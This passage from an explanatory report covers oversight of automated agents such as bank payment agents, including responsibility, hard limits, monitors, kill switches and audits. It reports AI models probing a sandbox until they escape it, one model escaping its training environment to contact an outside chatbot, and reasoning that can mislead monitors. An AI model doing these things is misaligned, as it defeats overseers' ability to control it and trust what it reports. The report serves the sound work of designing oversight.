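The argument is strongest for single decisions. A bank can't foresee that its agent will release a particular fraudulent transfer. But if tests show that the agent is wrong 0.4% of the time, a bank that gives it two million payments a day can foresee about 8,000 errors a day. The bank chose to accept those errors when it could have lowered the limit on each payment or kept the riskier payments for its officers. The remaining gap concerns kinds of failure that testing gave no sign of, such as the agent accepting a caller's claim to be a detective. The bank still knew that surprises were possible and decided how much money the agent could access.

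The law can also require compensation for harm without finding anyone at fault. Employers often pay for harm their employees do at work, and in many countries dog owners pay for bites they had no reason to expect. Legislators could likewise make banks compensate customers for any harm their automated agents cause. That would settle who pays, though a customer may also want to know why the harm happened and whether anyone has stopped it from happening again.

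### Control without approving each decision

The phrase *meaningful human control* comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where campaigners used it without agreeing on what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that control must meet if people are to remain responsible.

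The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. Suppose a bank wants its agent to release large first payments only if there is evidence of a real purchase. An agent that releases them because the supplier is in the EU may match the officers' decisions for a year, but it doesn't track the bank's reason. The bank could test this by changing the supplier's country while keeping the signed contract, then removing the contract while keeping the original country.

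The *tracing* condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and accept that others may rightly blame them for its effects. Naming someone as responsible isn't enough. Anyone could look up who had authorised Aave's price cap agent, but apparently nobody had worked out how its hard limit could distort an update. On a strict reading, Aave failed the tracing condition despite its excellent records.

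Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires a human in the loop. An agent that acts alone could meet both if its designers had tested it well and someone competent had accepted responsibility for it. A reviewer who approves an agent's request after eight seconds, without understanding how the agent produced it, counts as a human in the loop under the usual definition but does not help meet either condition.

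Tracking is at least partly measurable. Luo and colleagues effectively tested it with paired programming tasks and found that agents barely tracked whether someone else was already handling a risk.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions help a bank see whether anyone controls its agent, but the bank still has to decide whose reasons count, which is harder. A price that was too low made Aave's lenders safer and cost its borrowers about a million dollars. The furniture maker wants its press, the bank's directors want lower fraud losses, and the officer wants to avoid a mistake. Johanna Thoma's moral proxy problem applies here, because an agent that tracks the directors' reasons perfectly may ignore the customer's.

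### The person nearest the accident

When a rule keeps a person involved, that person can also be blamed if the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the accidents Elish studied, the nearest human operator absorbed the blame, which protected the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. In one of them, the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the plane. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had left them out of practice and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

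Much the same pattern appeared in 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised her inattention but also found that Uber had an inadequate safety culture and had failed to guard against the complacency that such a job produces. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the driver with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

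Experiments suggest that people often assign blame this way. In Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), members of the public who were told about crashes of cars under shared control blamed the driver more than the machine when both had made a mistake. An officer who approves an agent's fraudulent transfer would be in a similar position, because the officer's name is on the approval and the software's error is harder to picture.

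Companies can encourage this by how they describe their products. *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a Data & Society primer by Passi and Singh, quotes OpenAI's assurance that users of its ChatGPT agent are "always in control" because it asks permission before important actions and they can interrupt it. Passi and Singh object that this presents the user as responsible, and that overseeing an agent is neither easy nor natural unless its builders deliberately make it possible.

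Elish's cases don't show how often the nearest person takes the blame, since she chose them to illustrate a pattern, and others that don't fit it are easy to find. The SEC took action against Knight Capital, which paid $12 million, and not against the technician who missed a server. The Überlingen collision is a mixed case. In 2004, a man who had lost his wife and children in the collision killed the controller. Three years later, a Swiss court convicted four other employees of the air traffic control company, three of them managers, of negligent homicide over the conditions that had left the controller working alone.

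In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, whose experiments with Yiling Chen showed that people couldn't tell when a risk score was accurate, examined 41 such policies from around the world. He argues that they depend on abilities that people mostly lack, and that they also do harm. An agency can respond to doubts about a faulty algorithm by pointing out that a human makes the final decision, and so keep using it.

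Green's first claim has strong experimental support. The second is plausible but harder to establish, because nobody has observed what the same agencies would have done without the policies. Some might have dropped the algorithm, while others might have used it without human review. That would have been worse for people like the families in Allegheny County, where staff corrected many of the tool's mistakes.

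He proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a say in approving it. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many errors overseers catch. The Financial Stability Board's suggestion that banks assess their own overseers comes closer, but it is voluntary and the assessment would not be independent.

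### Answering for the bounds

Elish and Green give good reasons against putting responsibility on the reviewer of each decision, but they don't show that nobody can be held responsible. The people who set an agent's bounds decide what it may do, how much it can lose and who watches it, usually with weeks to think and access to the test results. They can foresee and prevent errors much better than an officer who has eight seconds to review a decision, so they better meet Matthias's conditions for responsibility, which are knowledge and control.

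Since 2016, each senior manager of a British bank has had a defined area of responsibility, and supervisors can penalise a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer system, which failed and caused months of disruption. The Prudential Regulation Authority later fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had relied on assurances from the company running the new system without doing enough to check that the company was ready. A manager who switches on an automated agent because its vendor is confident it will work would be in much the same position.

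That arrangement is weaker when an agent combines one company's model with another's software and the bank's instructions, because each party can blame another's part for a failure. Breeden lists liability for agents' mistaken or fraudulent payments among the questions regulators still have to settle. The Financial Stability Board advises banks to record who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, which helps within a bank but doesn't bind its suppliers.

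Managers may also respond to personal liability by shifting it to their subordinates. The easiest way for a head of payments to show that they took reasonable steps might be to make an officer approve every transfer, then point to that approval when a transfer goes wrong. To prevent this, a supervisor would need to ask for evidence that the officer had the time and information to catch the error. If the officer was getting four hundred requests a day, whoever designed that workload should have to explain it.

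## Oversight mechanisms and how much each can catch

A bank can oversee a payments agent by having an officer approve every transfer, testing the agent before giving it any authority, restricting what each action can do, watching the agent while it works, and checking some of its decisions afterwards. It will probably need several of these methods, because a per-payment limit that blocks one wrong payment of €2 million won't stop a thousand wrong payments of €2,000.

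### Before the agent has any authority

In *shadow running*, the agent gets the same live cases as the officers and records what it would have done, but its decisions have no effect. Someone then examines the cases where the agent and the officer disagree. The bank learns how the agent performs on the bank's own customers, which a vendor's test results may not show.

Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) compared the scores of a widely used sepsis-warning program with the records of 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The program missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although its scores were high enough for an alert in 18% of all stays. The study used past scores, but a hospital could learn the same thing by running the program in shadow mode for a few months, before doctors received any alerts.

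Shadow running finds frequent errors and tends to miss rare ones. If one transfer in 1,000 is fraudulent, a month with 5,000 transfers contains about five frauds, too few to distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one. Criminals also have no reason to probe an agent that can't release money.

Some failures appear only once an agent has real access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed, so the company paused access. A bank might follow shadow running with a period when the agent handles only small payments. During shadow running, the officers still do all their usual work, and someone also has to judge the disagreements between them and the agent.

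A *worst-case review* ignores how the agent normally behaves and asks what would happen if it took the most harmful actions its bounds allow. For a payments agent, a rough answer is

largest loss = limit per payment × payments per minute × minutes until someone stops it.

If each payment is limited to €50,000, the agent makes 20 payments a minute, and stopping it takes half an hour, the largest possible loss is €30 million. That is ten times what the furniture maker's bank allows its payments department to lose in a year. To stay within that allowance, the bank would also have to cap the total value of payments, or be sure of stopping the agent within three minutes.

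This calculation doesn't estimate how likely the loss is, and it covers only the harms somebody thinks of. At Aave, the reviewers would have had to consider an update that the hard limit let through only in part. The evidence for worst-case reviews also comes mostly from failures that such a review would have caught, and nobody counts the reviews that missed a danger.

Writing the reasoning down at least lets others look for gaps. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing the reinforcement-learning runs that train its most advanced models. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability makes it harder to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear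 power.

### Before each action

A hard limit can stop a bad action even if nobody understands why it is bad. A payment system that blocks everything above €50,000 will block a €240,000 transfer whether the agent misread an invoice or was fooled by someone posing as a detective. It won't stop a wrong payment of €49,000, and a thief can get around it by splitting a large sum into smaller payments.

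Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested splitting in their simulation of purchasing agents. An attacker who divided a $1.5 million transfer into small orders got the whole sum past the individual limits. The shared budget added up exposure across orders, so it let through the same $459,000 however finely the attacker divided the money. A trusted registry identified each type of action from the tool and address used, rather than from the agent's own description, and counted anything it couldn't identify at the highest matching rate.

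Checking a limit takes a computer almost no time. A charge to the shared budget took 2.6 millionths of a second in Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's test, though a real ledger would be slower because it has to save each entry. The main drawback is that the limit also blocks some honest work.

A hard limit also has to hold against an agent that looks for a way around it. OpenAI describes a model that tried to post its work on the website GitHub from inside a *sandbox*, a closed environment for running code that was supposed to block outside access. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the work, whereas earlier models had given up. A bank should therefore retest its limits whenever it installs a more capable model, even if nothing else has changed.

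The bank can also simulate an action on a copy of the system and inspect the result before the action takes effect. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, calls for thorough validation and simulation before a blockchain transaction because nobody can reverse it afterwards. Simulation is good at exposing technical faults, such as an instruction that would debit the wrong account, and it would have exposed Aave's faulty price update. But simulating a payment on a copy of the bank's ledger can't reveal that the supplier is an impostor.

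The real system may also change between the simulation and the action. On public blockchains, traders can see pending transactions and profit by placing their own first, so a trade may go through at a worse price than in the simulation. Keeping an accurate copy of the system is fairly easy for a blockchain, because its data are public, but could be expensive for a bank with dozens of connected systems.

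*Co-approval* requires a second party to agree before an action goes ahead. On a blockchain, a transaction can require several digital signatures, so a thief who steals one key can't move the money. Co-approval is much weaker against an honest mistake if the second party relies on the same information as the first. An officer who sees only the agent's summary will mostly repeat the agent's judgement, and reviewers in experiments approved many unsafe requests. The furniture maker's finance director would be a better second party, because the director knows whether the company ordered a press and the bank can call on a number it already has.

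Human review takes time, and Kandikatla and Radeljić warn that it can hinder the response in emergencies. For fraud detection, they suggest that people monitor the system and step in periodically, so that operations don't slow down. This suits holds better than releases, because the bank may be unable to reverse a release.

Escalation limits the delay by sending only some cases to an officer. Suppose an agent makes 40 errors in 1,000 transfers, and 24 of them are among the 150 decisions in which it has less than 90% confidence. If the bank escalates those 150, the other 16 errors go through without review. Raising the threshold to 99% might escalate 500 cases, including 30 of the errors. The officer would then have more than three times as many cases to review for six more errors, and may read each case less carefully.

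The agent made the remaining ten errors with near certainty. A confidence threshold high enough to catch them would send reviewers more cases than they could handle. These errors may be the most dangerous, because a competent fraudster tries to make a transfer look ordinary, which raises the agent's confidence.

Escalation based on value or irreversibility doesn't depend on the agent's confidence. Separate software can check whether the amount exceeds €50,000, and the bank can list irreversible actions in advance. Either rule would send the €240,000 transfer to the officer even if the agent were fully confident. These rules also send the officer many correct decisions. A value threshold misses errors on smaller amounts, so a bank might combine it with a confidence threshold.

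### Monitoring by people and other machines

People can't read everything a busy agent does, so companies increasingly use AI to monitor AI. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything worrying to automated investigators that cost more to run. The investigators examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.

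The system pages staff for the most serious alarms, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a sensible default because staff who are still unsure after half an hour have to stop the model. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

Monitoring a whole sequence can catch a plan whose individual steps look harmless, as in Hossain and colleagues' example of the invoice rows sent to an auditor. But it still depends on the information available to the monitor. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that a model's reasoning does not always accurately reflect its motives. A monitor that relies mainly on that reasoning could therefore miss cases where it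 is misleading.

A monitor also adds little if it has the same blind spots as the agent. Suppose the agent makes 40 errors in 1,000 decisions, and half of them come from a weakness that similar models share, such as failing to notice when a fraudster imitates a known supplier's invoice. A monitor built on a similar model would probably miss those 20 errors.

| Monitoring | Errors that remain |
|---|---|
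| None | 40 |
| A monitor that catches 90% of all errors | 4 |
| A monitor that catches 90% of the other errors but none from the shared weakness | 22 |
| Two monitors of that kind | about 20 |
| One monitor of that kind, and a cruder one that catches 40% of all errors | about 13 |

The second similar monitor removes only about two more errors, while the cruder but different one removes about nine. For a payments agent, the different monitor could be a simple rule that compares the account number on an invoice with the one on the supplier's earlier invoices. Such a rule is worse than a language model at almost everything else, but its result doesn't depend on how well a letter is written.

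Shared blind spots are common even when people try to avoid them. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986), 27 programmers at two universities separately wrote programs to the same specification. Each program was reliable, but several failed on the same inputs far more often than if their faults had been independent. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) found that when two language models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of test questions. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

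Buying the monitor from another supplier therefore solves only part of the problem. The bank could measure the overlap by planting errors and counting how many get past both the agent and the monitor, but planted errors reveal only the weaknesses that someone thought to test. The *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) adds that when developers use AI to oversee AI, people may struggle to understand and verify the oversight.

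### Stopping an operation

The fastest controls don't need anyone to notice a fault. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010, when some brokers were letting customers trade through them without any checks. Brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange must now have controls that reject an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks wrong, or if it seems to duplicate another order. With narrow exceptions, brokers must control these checks themselves.

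The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's software failed in 2012, and the SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight. In about 45 minutes, the software bought about $3.5 billion of stocks Knight didn't want and sold short another $3.15 billion. At a steady pace, that is about $2.5 million a second, so Knight's $2 million limit could have stopped the trading within about a second if Knight had connected it to the software that sent orders.

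The same limit would not have stopped a program that traded badly in small amounts. Someone has to notice that kind of fault and use a *kill switch*, which halts the whole system. EU rules require algorithmic trading firms to be able to cancel all their unfilled orders immediately.

An automatic shutdown can fail, and noticing the problem takes time. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models escaped from a restricted training environment and contacted an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for about two and a half more hours before someone stopped it by hand.

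OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sets out the company's safeguards from training to deployment. Its research systems now include a central stop control, which OpenAI's *Control Room* says halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the software checks whether a job still has permission each time it asks the model for more output, and refuses if someone has stopped the job. The delay arises because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. Monitoring models can also pause a job without waiting for a person.

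In the September incident, a working stop of this kind would have saved most of the two and a half hours, but not the 18 minutes before them. At 20 payments a minute, a payments agent would release 360 payments in 18 minutes and about 12 in 35 seconds. So once the kill switch works, the bank gains more from noticing faults sooner than from making the switch faster.

If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until it is working again. Engineers call this *failing closed*. It suits research, where a false alarm mostly delays work. But a bank that did the same would leave honest suppliers unpaid whenever the control broke down, and an aircraft can't stop in flight. The designers of each operation have to decide in advance which state is safe, and this may differ between actions. A bank could block all large releases when the control fails but let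 salary payments continue under fixed rules.

Halting an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Refusing a model's next request won't restore a file it has deleted. Cancelling Knight's unfilled orders would still have left the firm with billions of dollars in positions, which it had to close at a loss. Whoever stops a payments agent needs a list of the payments it has sent, those it has only prepared and those it hasn't looked at. Without it, staff might pay some suppliers twice and others not at all.

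### Checking decisions afterwards

In a *sampled audit*, someone checks a random selection of the agent's past decisions. If a share p of all decisions is wrong, the chance that n checked decisions include at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, n must be about 3/p. The table assumes that the checker recognises every error and spends five minutes on each decision.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Working time |
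|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 250 | 748 | 62 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 250,000 hours |

If the checker recognises only half of the errors, all these numbers roughly double. By the same calculation, an audit that finds no errors in 299 decisions shows only that the error rate is probably below 1%. Simulations have the same limitation. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's shared budget never exceeded the company's tolerance in 300 runs, but their 95% interval for the chance of exceeding it extends to 1.3%.

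Sampling can measure frequent small errors but is unlikely to find rare large ones. Suppose one in 100 of a bank's payments contains an error costing €50, and one in a million causes a loss of €5 million. The small errors cost the bank an average of 50 cents per payment, and the large ones cost €5. An audit of 1,000 payments would find about ten small errors, enough for a rough estimate of their cost, but would have only a 0.1% chance of including a large one. In the other 99.9% of audits, the bank would conclude that errors cost it about 50 cents per payment, when the true figure is €5.50.

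The bank can improve on this by checking every payment above a certain value and sampling the rest, as financial auditors often do. This helps with large losses from single payments, but not much with a fault that affects thousands of small payments in one afternoon, because an audit at the end of the month would find it too late. Hard limits on the total suit both problems better because they act before the money has gone.

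An *incident review* starts from a known failure and works back to its causes. It can reveal a weakness that no sample would have found, but only after someone has noticed the failure and only if the records are good enough. For payments by software agents, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists the information a market needs, including who authorised an action, what mandate constrained it, which counterparty the agent chose and whether the service arrived. An agent may also rely on another company's model, data or digital wallet, so the bank should secure access to that company's relevant records before anything goes wrong.

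Reviews of near misses can find weaknesses before they cause a loss. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and air traffic controllers, who get some protection from penalties for unintentional mistakes they report. AI companies have started publishing reports on their own models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. But a company that chooses which cases to publish may leave out the most embarrassing ones, so the number of published cases is weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

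Appeals cost the bank little because the people affected look for the errors, but many of them never appeal. KFF, an American health-policy organisation, found that private Medicare plans refused 3.4 million requests to approve treatment in 2022. Patients and doctors appealed against only 9.9% of those refusals, although 83.2% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. People made many of these decisions, so the figures don't measure software errors, but they suggest that a low number of appeals is weak evidence that decisions are correct.

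### Keeping people able to take over

After the agent is stopped, somebody has to run the operation, possibly with less practice than before the bank installed it. Research on pilots suggests which skills fade. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning had held up fairly well, even though they rarely practised. They had more trouble with tasks that required thinking, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. A payments officer may likewise remember which buttons to press but be slow to notice that a supplier's pattern of invoices has changed.

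A *takeover drill* has staff practise running the operation after a simulated failure. It works best if they can't predict what will happen. In an earlier study (2013), Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies such as a stall. The pilots did well when the emergency was presented as in training, but responded more slowly and less consistently when it came unexpectedly. If a bank switches off its agent at ten o'clock on the first Monday of every month, its officers can prepare in advance, so the drill is a poor test of how they would handle an unexpected failure.

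Drills take a few hours and can include rare disasters, but they don't keep officers familiar with ordinary customers. *Periodic manual operation* does, because officers decide a share of real cases without seeing the agent's answer. This takes working time, and some decisions will be worse if the agent is better than the officers. The bank can partly offset these drawbacks by comparing the officers' decisions with the agent's on the same transfers, which amounts to ongoing shadow running on a small scale.

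Skilled officers still need enough time. Suppose the agent stops at 4:40 pm with 300 transfers waiting, and each transfer takes an officer three minutes. Five officers can decide about 33 of them before payments close at 5 pm. Deciding all 300 would take 45 officers, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. It would be cheaper for the bank to agree in advance which payments go first, which can wait until Monday and who may extend the deadline, and to include those decisions in the drills.
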